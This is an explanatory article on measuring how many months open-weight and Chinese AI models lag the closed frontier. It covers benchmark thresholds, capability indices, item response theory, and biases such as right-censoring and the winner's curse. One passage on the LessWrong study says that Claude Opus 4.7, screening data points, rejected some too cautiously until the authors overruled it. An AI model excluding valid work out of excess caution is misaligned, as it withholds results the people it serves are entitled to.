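# Lead times between frontier AI developers and how they are measured

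## What it means to be months ahead

Lead time, in artificial intelligence, is the time between one developer reaching a level of capability and another reaching the same level. The same interval is the follower's lag. Estimates usually give it in months, and most concern frontier models, the general-purpose systems whose capability is at or near the best shown by any available model at a given date. In late 2026 these included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Evidence of developers' relative positions comes mainly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or programming jobs, with a rule for scoring the answers. Some organisations combine many benchmarks into an index that gives each model a single score.

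Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are closed models. Customers can use them only through the developer's own service or a licensed host, and the developer keeps the parameters private. Parameters are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter the model.

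People mostly compare the leading laboratory with its closest rivals, closed models with open-weight ones, or the United States with China. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, points out that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the frontier US models are closed, so an estimate for open-weight models often doubles as an estimate for China. But Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists among the month's closed releases, is Chinese, and Amazon's open-weight Ergo is American. Such exceptions can matter a good deal. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model of any country, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, while the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

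Governments care about the lag partly because it determines how long a dangerous capability stays inside guarded services before anyone can download it. The British and US governments each run their own comparisons, through the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) respectively. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that the US lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Companies care about the lag because customers may settle for a model that is slightly behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that recent open models can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. Forecasters use the lag as a rule of thumb. The rule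 in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* is that whatever worries people about the best American models will arrive from China about six months later.

### Lag and score gap

In a hypothetical case with two laboratories, the leader releases models that score 40, 50 and 60 on a benchmark in months 0, 4 and 8. In month 9, the follower releases a model that scores 50.

- The lag at a given level is the date on which the follower first reached that level minus the date on which the leader first reached it. At level 50 it is 9 − 4 = 5 months.
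- The score gap is the difference between the two best scores on the same day. In month 9 it is 60 − 50 = 10 points.
- The backward-looking gap is today's date minus the date on which the frontier first reached the follower's present score. In month 9 it is 9 − 4 = 5 months.
- The forward-looking gap is the time that the follower will still need, counting from today, to reach today's frontier. In month 9 nobody knows it. If the follower gets to 60 in month 15, the forward-looking gap in month 9 will turn out to have been 6 months, and the lag at level 60 will be 15 − 8 = 7 months.

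The lag at level 50 and the backward-looking gap are equal in month 9 only because the follower has just released its model. By month 12, if it has released nothing more, the lag at level 50 is still 5 months, but the backward-looking gap has grown to 8. Raschka's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro show the same growth. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model with an equal or higher score. By 3 December the count had risen to 93 days, solely because 29 more days had passed. One person may therefore quote two months and another three without disagreeing.

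Neither number measures how far away the current frontier is. yaroslavvb (2026) gives this warning in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which defines the gap as *D* − *T*, where *D* is the open model's release date and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached its score. In June 2026, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. A closed model had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best closed model scored 60. The 3.4-month gap doesn't measure how long the remaining nine points would take.

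News reports often state the score gap as a percentage, which is easy to mistake for a measure of time. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives an October figure of around 3 per cent. Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how fast the frontier was rising on the same scale.

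Percentages also depend heavily on the scale. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which puts the Chinese model 28 per cent lower. Six days later, Raschka gave the same two models' scores on the Progress Index, which is by the same company, as 368 and 337, a difference of 8 per cent.

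People usually want to know the forward-looking gap, which always involves a forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated both the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps in July 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks. The backward-looking gap for Chinese models was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Extending the Chinese trend line, scaling01 expected Chinese models to reach the estimated score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after that model's release, with a 90 per cent band of roughly 9 to 14 months. Forward-looking estimates often count from the leader's release date, as this one does. The wait from the day of the forecast was a little under eight months.

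Extrapolations of this kind can go badly wrong. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) fitted a straight line to the shrinking open-weight lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it reached zero around 3 December 2026. He did not take the result seriously, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. The lag was not zero on that date, at least on the Progress Index, where Raschka put it at 93 days.

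### Which date a lag belongs to

To see whether followers are catching up, an analyst has to put many past lags in chronological order, but each lag has a start date and an end date. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model, came out on 20 January 2025, 130 days behind by Raschka's count. Counting back 130 days gives 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview. The analyst could date this lag to either September 2024 or January 2025.

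Filing lags under the leader's date, when the lead opened, distorts the recent end of the record. A lag's length is known only once the follower has arrived, so any completed lag behind a release from three months ago is at most three months long. Longer ones are still running and are missing from the record. Suppose that half of all lags have always been two months and half eight, with an average of five. Among the levels that the leader reached four months ago, only the two-month lags have ended, so the average for that date is two. A chart of these averages would fall towards the present even though followers had not become any faster. Statisticians call this right-censoring, and it also arises when a medical trial ends while some of the patients are still alive.

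Filing each lag under the follower's date avoids this. The lag is complete when it enters the record and no later release can change it, so an analyst can fairly compare an entry for late 2026 with one for early 2025. However, the record then describes only gaps that followers have just closed. A follower that releases nothing for a year adds no entries, no matter how far the leader has advanced.

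A lag calculated daily also counts the time spent waiting between releases. For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May, calculated how much earlier the frontier had reached the same level, and averaged the results. The average lag was four months, and the average score gap was 8 ECI points.

### The choices behind an estimate

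Measuring the gap requires deciding which capability to compare, which models to include, which dates to use, and when a follower has caught up.

The choice of capability alone can change the estimated lag by several months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists estimates that put open-weight models four months behind in general capability (May 2026), about seven in reasoning about the assembly of IKEA furniture (September) and six to seven in cyber capability (October). These estimates have different dates, but a similar spread can appear within a single article. In one, scaling01 placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. A follower can be level in coding and well behind in mathematics, and an index hides that difference when it weights and combines the results.

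The measured lead also depends on which models count as frontier models. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass its checks, and laboratories also have models that nobody outside can use. Epoch AI includes only models with enough public benchmark results, and warns that its estimate may understate the gap because the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best work. The choice of follower model matters too, as the difference between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo shows.

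The measured lead between two models depends on which dates are compared. A model can be dated from its first use by the developer's staff, its announcement, its general release or, if it is open-weight, the release of its weights. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its employees had access from 24 February, according to scaling01's account of the company's documentation. That 42-day difference is about as long as some of the leads being measured. Most estimates use the public release date for both developers, which is at least consistent, and the delays cancel out if both hold their models back for equally long.

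The rule for a tie may be the choice that readers notice least, but it can change the gap by months. Scores rise in steps as models are released, and two models seldom have exactly the same score. If the follower in the invented case instead scored 54 in month 9, the gap would be one month measured from the leader's nearest model above that score (60 in month 8) and five months measured from its nearest model below (50 in month 4). A straight line between those two releases passes 54 in month 5.6, for a gap of 3.4 months. scaling01 reports the low and high figures as a range and prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both sides, though these hide any sudden break in the trend.

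The measured gap also depends on the definition when there is an exact tie. With the follower at 50, as in the original case, the frontier stood at the follower's level from month 4 until the leader released its next model in month 8. The backward-looking gap defined above counts from the start of that period, which gives five months. In comparing the two countries, Epoch AI says it counts from the last time the leading US model was the same or worse, treating scores within one ECI point as equal. Applied to the invented laboratories, that wording gives one month.

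Each score is an estimate, so measuring a lead also requires deciding how to treat measurement error. In its open-weight study, Epoch AI refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having plausibly caught up with an earlier closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the refits. This lenient test gave a lag of four months. If Epoch AI had required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the same data would have given a lag of six months.

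## Time to match a benchmark score

*How far behind are open models?* (2026), a study posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, measures the lag at many score levels on 17 benchmarks. Its authors proceed as follows:

1. They fix a series of score levels on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart.
2. At each level, they start a clock on the release date of the first closed model to reach it.
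3. They stop the clock on the release date of the first open-weight model to reach the same level. The time on the clock is one data point, which they file under the open model's date.
4. They throw out data points that repeat or mislead. When the same two models come first at several levels of one benchmark, they count the pair once. When a major model never took the test but would probably have reached the level first, and its absence could change the lag a good deal, they drop the level.

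Epoch AI's published scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, are enough to calculate the time to match a score by hand for 2023 and 2024. The calculation here covers only closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek.

| Level | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Claude 2 (35%), 11 July 2023 | Llama 3 70B (38%), 18 April 2024 | 9.3 months |
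| 40% | GPT-4 Turbo (43%), 6 November 2023 | DeepSeek-V2 (42%), 7 May 2024 | 6.0 months |
| 45% | Gemini 1.5 Pro (45%), 15 February 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (51%), 23 July 2024 | 5.2 months |
| 50% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (56%), 20 June 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (51%), 23 July 2024 | 1.1 months |

If the levels had been one point apart, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-V2 would have produced the same six-month gap at both 40 and 41 per cent, and the rule on repeats would have removed one of the two results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also passed 55 per cent, but no Meta or DeepSeek model in Epoch AI's table did, so that level gives no data point.

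The 30 per cent level shows why the fourth step needs judgement. The earliest GPT-4 in the table is the June 2023 version, which scored 33 per cent, and Llama 3 70B passed it ten months later. But OpenAI first released GPT-4 in March 2023, and if that version was as good, the lag was 13 months.

Llama 3.1 405B matched two closed-model score levels on GPQA on the same day, with very different lags. A reader of the LessWrong study objected to a similar case. At one level of ARC-AGI-2, a test made of abstract visual puzzles, the study put Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 about ten months behind, although the first closed model to outscore it had come out only six months earlier. The authors replied that closed models had reached that level ten months before, and Kimi K2.5 was the first open model to do the same. This is a fair way to count how long each capability stayed exclusive to closed models, but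 it overestimates how far behind the newest open model is, because a model that passes several levels at once is also assigned the older lags for levels its predecessors never reached. Llama 3.1 405B's two GPQA lags average just over three months, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed the higher level only 33 days before Llama did.

### Public and private benchmarks

The LessWrong study uses about 110 data points. The best open-weight models of 2026 were 4 to 6 months behind the closed frontier on its nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on its eight private ones. Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, such as GPQA Diamond, but the organisation that runs a private benchmark withholds them so that developers cannot train on them. The private benchmarks include FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and WeirdML, a set of odd machine-learning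 tasks that the study's authors run.

The results depend a good deal on which data points the authors included. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 accepted or rejected each one and wrote a justification. The authors then reviewed these decisions and overruled some, always to include data points they thought the model had rejected too cautiously. They also made several spot checks of the final data against the raw scores. The code, data and justifications are public, so anyone can redo the selection with stricter rules.

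The authors suspect that the private lag is almost twice the public one because developers of open models leave some benchmark questions in their training data, tune their models towards the tests, or both. Either practice raises scores on public tests above the models' real ability, so open models reach each score level early and the measured lag shrinks. The authors think this also happens, to a lesser extent, on private tests, because developers train on the kinds of task that benchmarks tend to contain. They also suggest, in what they label speculation, that the lag on real work is longer still, because the big closed laboratories have more varied data, more business customers and less need to pursue high benchmark scores.

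The private benchmarks also differ from the public ones in what they test. When the authors sorted their benchmarks by skill, the lag was clearly longest in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private. It is therefore impossible to tell from these data how much of the longer lag comes from secret questions and how much from hard reasoning. The authors think secrecy matters more, but say they have too few data points to conclude much about the categories.

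Some private tests are also less private than others. According to Our World in Data, only 12 FrontierMath problems are public, but OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset of the rest. On the hardest tier, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems, with solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 are only semi-private, because testers have to send the questions to a closed model through its developer's own service. Any leak of this kind raises closed models' scores, so they reach a given score earlier and the measured lag is longer. The LessWrong post points this out and adds that it counts against its conclusion. Some of the difference between the public and private results may therefore come from advantages that closed developers have on the private tests.

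Six of the 17 benchmarks avoid most of these problems, because one independent body ran every model in a comparable way. Three are public (GPQA Diamond and two mathematics tests, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME) and three are private (WeirdML, SimpleBench and the time horizons of METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task a model can complete). Comparing only those six would test the effect of secrecy more cleanly, but with far fewer data points.

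### How the lag has changed

In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about a year. TIME reported that Epoch's researchers had analysed the benchmark scores and training compute of hundreds of notable models released since 2018. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release.

That figure, too, depends on the benchmark. *LLaMa*, a page in Andy Matuschak's public notes, lists some of the scores behind it. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.6 per cent, about two points above the original GPT-4, and the 70-billion-parameter version fell just short of GPT-4 with 86.0, so 16 months looks right for that benchmark. On HumanEval, a programming test, even the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, beat GPT-4 by 5.6 points, so a larger open model had probably passed GPT-4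 earlier. On GPQA Diamond, Llama 3 70B passed GPT-4 in April 2024, after about 13 months.

In the LessWrong data, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 reached several score levels 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. It has since grown on both public and private benchmarks. The result barely changes when only Chinese open models are counted, except before July 2024, when the Chinese lag was notably longer. The LessWrong analysis argues that the growth is probably real, because two groups of benchmarks with no test in common show the same pattern, but it does not call this proof. The groups do share models, however, and the rule on repeats applies only within a benchmark, so o1-preview and R1 can supply one data point on each of several tests. That single pair may account for much of the low point on both curves.

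Other records show different trends. In yaroslavvb's data, which use the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the gap was widest in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus after 9.8 months. By June 2026 it had narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 only weeks apart, but V3 marks the widest gap in one record and R1 the narrowest in the other. Nearly all later results therefore look like catching up when compared with V3 and like falling behind when compared with R1.

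*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's index-based average rose only slightly, from three months in its October 2025 estimate to four in May 2026. The newsletter Interconnects, written by a self-described advocate of open models, describes a steady gap of about six months, close to Dborin's flat average of just under five. Apart from those based on private benchmarks, most of these estimates for 2026 lie between two and six months. They are much weaker evidence for any trend in the gap than for its size.

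In September 2026, Epoch AI found a seven-month lag on furniture assembly, which falls between the public and private results of the LessWrong study. The test measures visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photos from three IKEA builds. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, so at an even pace of about 5 points a month, a model seven months behind would score some 36 points less than the leader. On a benchmark where progress was slow, the same lag would be only a few points. Three pieces of furniture are a narrow basis for a general estimate, but the result shows that a lag of more than half a year also occurs outside the LessWrong selection.

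### Errors that stretch or shrink the lag

Developers who report their own scores choose their own test settings, which can raise those scores. If only open developers do this, open models cross each score level earlier and the measured lag shrinks. This happened with Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of expert-level questions. Epoch AI's copy of the results contained almost no Chinese open models, so the LessWrong post added five by hand, using public or self-reported figures. Those five account for every first crossing by an open model on that test. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, around 70 per cent of all scores come from developers' technical reports, and the bias may partly cancel if open and closed developers' settings raise scores equally.

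Self-reported results can make a lead seem to disappear. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks in July 2026, and scaling01 counted the model ahead of Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them. Some of those wins may be genuine, but anyone who looked only at those 12 would conclude that Claude Fable 5 had no lead, despite the gap of over four months on the ECI.

The LessWrong authors acknowledge that their data for 2023 and 2024 are partly self-reported and say that the newer data are mostly better. They are also wary of mixing results from different independent testers. When a reader suggested adding DeepSeek V4 Pro's 46 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, as measured by the US government's CAISI, they were reluctant because CAISI had not run the models in the same setting as the other results. The reader's figures show how much that can matter, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 63 per cent in CAISI's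 run and about 69 per cent officially.

Every benchmark score is partly luck, and this lengthens the measured lag. The first model to pass a given level is more likely than most to have been lucky, a bias that statisticians call the winner's curse. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to pass a level early by luck. In the GPQA example, Claude 2 only just reached 35 per cent, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way. If it had scored one point lower, the lag would have been measured from GPT-4 Turbo, four months later, and would have been 5.4 months instead of 9.3.

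Small tests are especially prone to the winner's curse. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on the 48 problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, once through the web app and once through its own testing software. The model solved six problems each time and eight different problems across the two runs. Six problems is a score of 13 per cent and eight is 17 per cent, so two problems can decide whether a model crosses the 15 per cent level. The LessWrong post acknowledges the winner's curse and suggests that the statistical model behind the ECI could help to estimate its size, but the post's published lags are not corrected for it.

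Hosting can also make open models look worse than they are. Testers may avoid a Chinese developer's own service to keep their questions secret, and instead run the open model through another company that promises not to store data. Such hosts sometimes serve a model with small faults that lower its scores, so it appears to match a given score later and the measured lag grows. The problem mainly affects private benchmarks, where the measured lag is longest. The authors take this precaution on WeirdML, and they say METR and Epoch AI do the same on their private tests. Comparing several hosts often exposes a bad one, but the authors admit they cannot rule out subtle faults.

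Missing models can bias the measured lag in either direction. If a benchmark leaves out the first closed model to reach a level, the lag is measured from a later model and comes out too short. Leaving out the first open model makes the lag too long, or removes the level from the data if no later open model reaches it. One reader noted that METR had not measured any Chinese model since Kimi K2 in November 2025. The authors replied that very few benchmarks cover both sides well over a long period with comparable results, so they have to judge each level separately.

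One untested model could still shift the current estimate. The same reader asked what would happen if DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, officially scored 40 or 52 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The authors agreed that this would add lags of about five months at the higher levels and eight or nine at the lower ones, and said that such scores could affect their results. They had expected the model to shorten the gap more than it had so far. The surest remedy is to test the missing models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier study based on WeirdML alone, tested every major older model its researchers could find, back to the GPT-4 of June 2023.

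Once both sides score near the maximum, a benchmark cannot show a lead. RedMonk (2026) reports that models effectively solved GSM8K within 16 months of GPT-3.5's December 2022 result. By late 2024, DeepSeek's open model had matched Claude Sonnet on that test at about 96 per cent, but other benchmarks showed a gap between open and closed models. In a February 2025 update, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's o1 had beaten Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on MATH Level 5.

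The threshold method is less vulnerable to this problem because a saturated test stops producing new data points. But the mix of tests then changes over time. Early lags come from easy benchmarks such as GSM8K and MMLU, and later ones come from hard benchmarks such as FrontierMath. If open models take longer to catch up on hard tests, the average lag will grow even if they get no slower on any given test. This could account for some of the growth after January 2025 reported in the LessWrong analysis. Cloutier and colleagues deal with saturation by comparing models within each era and setting the era's best result to 100. On that scale, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, but the size of a point differs between eras.

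## Capability indices and how points become months

A capability index combines easy and hard tests into one score per model, so it can still distinguish models after individual benchmarks have saturated. Epoch AI builds the ECI with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. CAISI uses the same method to compare Chinese and American models.

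### Item response theory

The simplest version of the theory gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, on the same scale. The probability that the test-taker solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50 per cent. One more unit of ability raises it to 73 per cent and two more raise it to 88 per cent, while one unit less lowers it to 27 per cent. Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the recorded results.

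The method handles missing scores by using models that took several tests. Suppose model A took only an easy test, model B took only a hard one, and each scored 50 per cent. Model M took both, scoring 88 per cent on the easy test and 27 per cent on the hard one. M's ability is therefore two units above the difficulty of the easy test and one unit below that of the hard test. This makes the hard test three units more difficult than the easy one, and puts B's ability three units above A's. The formula also predicts that B would score 95 per cent on the easy test.

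The ECI applies this idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks and adds a slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) introduced the formula, in which a model's expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability moves a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. If they range from easy to very hard, scores rise slowly over a wide range of capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that such a benchmark has few questions testing any one level of capability, so its results are noisy.

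Epoch AI's *Methodology* page compares two benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. A model with an ECI of 145.4 should score 50 per cent on either one. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent. The same gain takes about 35 points on WeirdML because its slope is only 0.08. A model with an ECI 8 points above 145.4 should score about 84 per cent on ARC-AGI but only about 65 per cent on WeirdML, so the same difference in capability can look larger on one benchmark than on the other.

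Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their fit uses only the existing scores, and they dropped any model with three or fewer. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It requires at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent for each model, because a score near either end gives little information about ability. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is the hardest to estimate, because most models still score close to zero on them. Ho and colleagues think that their method overestimates it.

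### What a point means

The formula does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty does not change the predictions, nor does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. Epoch AI's scale has no maximum, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

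Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also reports that, when the index launched, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, an 8-point lead would mean a time horizon about three times as long.

Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in the table published with the May 2026 estimate and 161.7 in the 1 September edition. At the recent pace of the frontier, that 2.3-point increase equals two months of progress. Comparing one model's score from an older table with another's from a newer one can therefore produce a large error.

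Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on a fixed set of benchmarks, so no model can exceed 100. The method is easy to understand, but the weights are a matter of judgement, and models near the bottom or top of the scale bunch together. yaroslavvb ran into this bunching with version 4.1 of the index, which relies on difficult recent tests. That version ranked Solar Mini, a small open model, above stronger models of its time such as Llama 2 70B, and yaroslavvb had to remove Solar Mini by hand.

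The choice of index can double a lag. On the Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 has a lag of 3.4 months, counted from the release of GPT-5.4. In the September edition of the ECI, GLM-5.2 scores 152.0, below GPT-5.4's 156.5. The first closed model to score at least 152.0 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so the same rule gives GLM-5.2 a lag of 6.9 months.

### Epoch AI's two estimates

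Epoch AI published its first ECI estimate of the open-weight lag in October 2025. For January 2023 to October 2025, it found an average lag of 3.5 months, which it rounded to 3, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The lag varied widely over the period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in July 2024 Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and closed models did not pull ahead again until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

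The May 2026 estimate of the gap was 4 months in time and 8 points in score, with an interval of 7 to 11 points. It is weak evidence that the gap grew, because four months is well within the first estimate's interval and the two estimates were averaged differently. Epoch AI averaged the lag at each score level in October but the gap on each day in May, so a long wait for the next open model counted for more in May.

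The May procedure measures each day's gap from the latest date on which the record holder was not significantly better than the best open-weight model. In practice, the gap starts when a laboratory releases the first record holder that is significantly better.

For each refit, Epoch AI draws a new set of benchmark scores at random from the real set, so some scores appear more than once and others drop out. Statisticians call this a bootstrap. A record holder counts as clearly better than the open model only if the open model beats it in fewer than 5 per cent of the refits.

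Each comparison uses two scores from the same refit, because a refit can move the whole scale. In Epoch AI's May table, the interval for Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model at the time, runs from 3 points below its score to 8 above. The intervals for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are lopsided in almost the same way, which suggests that the three scores share much of their error. Comparing scores from the same refit removes this shared error.

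The 5 per cent rule favours the follower, since a closed model keeps its lead only if the data show it clearly. Wider error bars make a lead harder to show, so they shorten the measured lag. Testing a model on fewer benchmarks can widen its error bars and so make it look closer to the frontier. In an extreme case, Alibaba's closed model Qwen3-Max scores 143.8 in the September table, but its 90 per cent interval extends to 157.8, which leaves a 5 per cent chance that its true score is even higher. GPT-5's score is fixed at 150 by definition, so under the rule Qwen3-Max would count as having caught up with it despite scoring 6 points less.

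### One model, several lags

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. In the Epoch AI table of 1 September, it scores 151.0, between two former record holders, GPT-5 Pro (150.3) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.1). In the May table, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. The lags below all use the September scores.

| Starting point | Date | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's trend line passes 151.0 | 31 August 2025 | 7.6 months |
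| GPT-5 Pro, the last record holder below Kimi K2.6 | 7 October 2025 | 6.4 months |
| Straight line from GPT-5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro passes 151.0 | 18 October 2025 | 6.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro, the first record holder above Kimi K2.6 | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, the first record holder that is clearly better | 11 December 2025 | 4.3 months |

Someone could instead treat GPT-5 as the nearest equivalent, because it scored only 0.3 points less than GPT-5 Pro. Counting from 7 August 2025 would then give 8.4 months.

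The last row of the table approximates Epoch AI's rule, because applying the rule exactly requires the individual refits. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the published intervals imply that Kimi K2.6 would beat Gemini 3 Pro in about 9 per cent of refits and GPT-5.2 Pro in fewer than 1 per cent. It would therefore count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, and its lag would be measured from GPT-5.2 Pro. If every interval were twice as wide and the central scores stayed the same, Kimi K2.6 would also count as level with GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, the record holder of February 2026, and its lag would fall from 4.3 months to 1.5.

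The average over a period depends on the same choice, so Epoch AI's average rises from four months to six when the open model's central score has to be higher. The September scores can be used to track this stricter count from 1 January to 28 May.

| Best open-weight model | Time in first place, 2026 | First record holder with a higher score | Gap, first to last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | 1–26 January | o3 (147.1), 16 April 2025 | 8.5 to 9.4 months |
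| Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 27 January–6 April | GPT-5 (150.0), 7 August 2025 | 5.7 to 8.0 months |
| GLM-5.1 (150.9) | 7–19 April | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1), 18 November 2025 | 4.6 to 5.0 months |
| Kimi K2.6 (151.0) | 20 April–28 May | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1), 18 November 2025 | 5.0 to 6.3 months |

Averaged over all 148 days, the gap is 6.7 months. Revised scores or details of the averaging may explain why this is longer than Epoch AI's figure of six months. The daily figure ranged from 4.6 to 9.4 months, so an estimate for a single day can differ from the average by more than two months even when the rule and the scores stay the same.

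### Dividing points by a trend

A quicker way to convert a score gap into months is to divide it by the rate at which the best score is rising. Epoch AI's September analysis found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. At that rate, an 8-point gap equals 6.9 months. Epoch AI's earlier *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated the acceleration to April 2024, and Aigazine puts the trend since then at 15.3 points a year, which makes the gap 6.3 months. The uncertainty in the score gap matters more than the choice between these trends. At 14 points a year, Epoch AI's interval of 7 to 11 points becomes 6 to 9.4 months.

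The same five months of 2026 can therefore yield a lag of four months, six months or nearly seven. Division gives the longest lag partly because it uses the central scores without allowing for uncertainty, whereas the 5 per cent rule counts that uncertainty in the follower's favour. Division also assumes that the frontier rises evenly, when it moves in steps. On 20 April 2026, Kimi K2.6 was 7.6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, which converts to 6.5 months. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 10.7 points and the converted lag to 9.2 months, although the time since Gemini 3 Pro had grown by only three days.

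Dividing the score gap by the frontier's yearly gain can also give too short a lag. Before the reasoning models, the frontier rose by only about 6 points a year. When DeepSeek-V2 came out in May 2024, it was 3 points behind the best closed model, which converts to six months at that rate. But Epoch AI counted it as only just level with GPT-4, which had come out almost 14 months earlier. The score gap was small because the frontier had barely moved in the year after GPT-4.

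The leader's speed gives an estimate of how long ago the frontier was at the follower's level. Forecasting when the follower will reach today's frontier requires the follower's own speed, which is harder to estimate. From DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 to Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight score rose by about 9 points a year, and at that pace gaining 8 points would take almost 11 months. If the calculation ends with Kimi K3 in July 2026 instead, the speed rises to about 12 points a year and the forecast falls to eight months.

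### Uneven skills and missing models

All these figures depend on summarising a model's abilities in a single number. Ho and colleagues accept that no single number can describe those abilities and say they chose one for simplicity. They checked how well it predicted individual benchmark scores. On average, the predictions accounted for 81 per cent of the variation between models for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 per cent for those with more than 25. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues treat this pattern as weak evidence that the two developers favour different skills.

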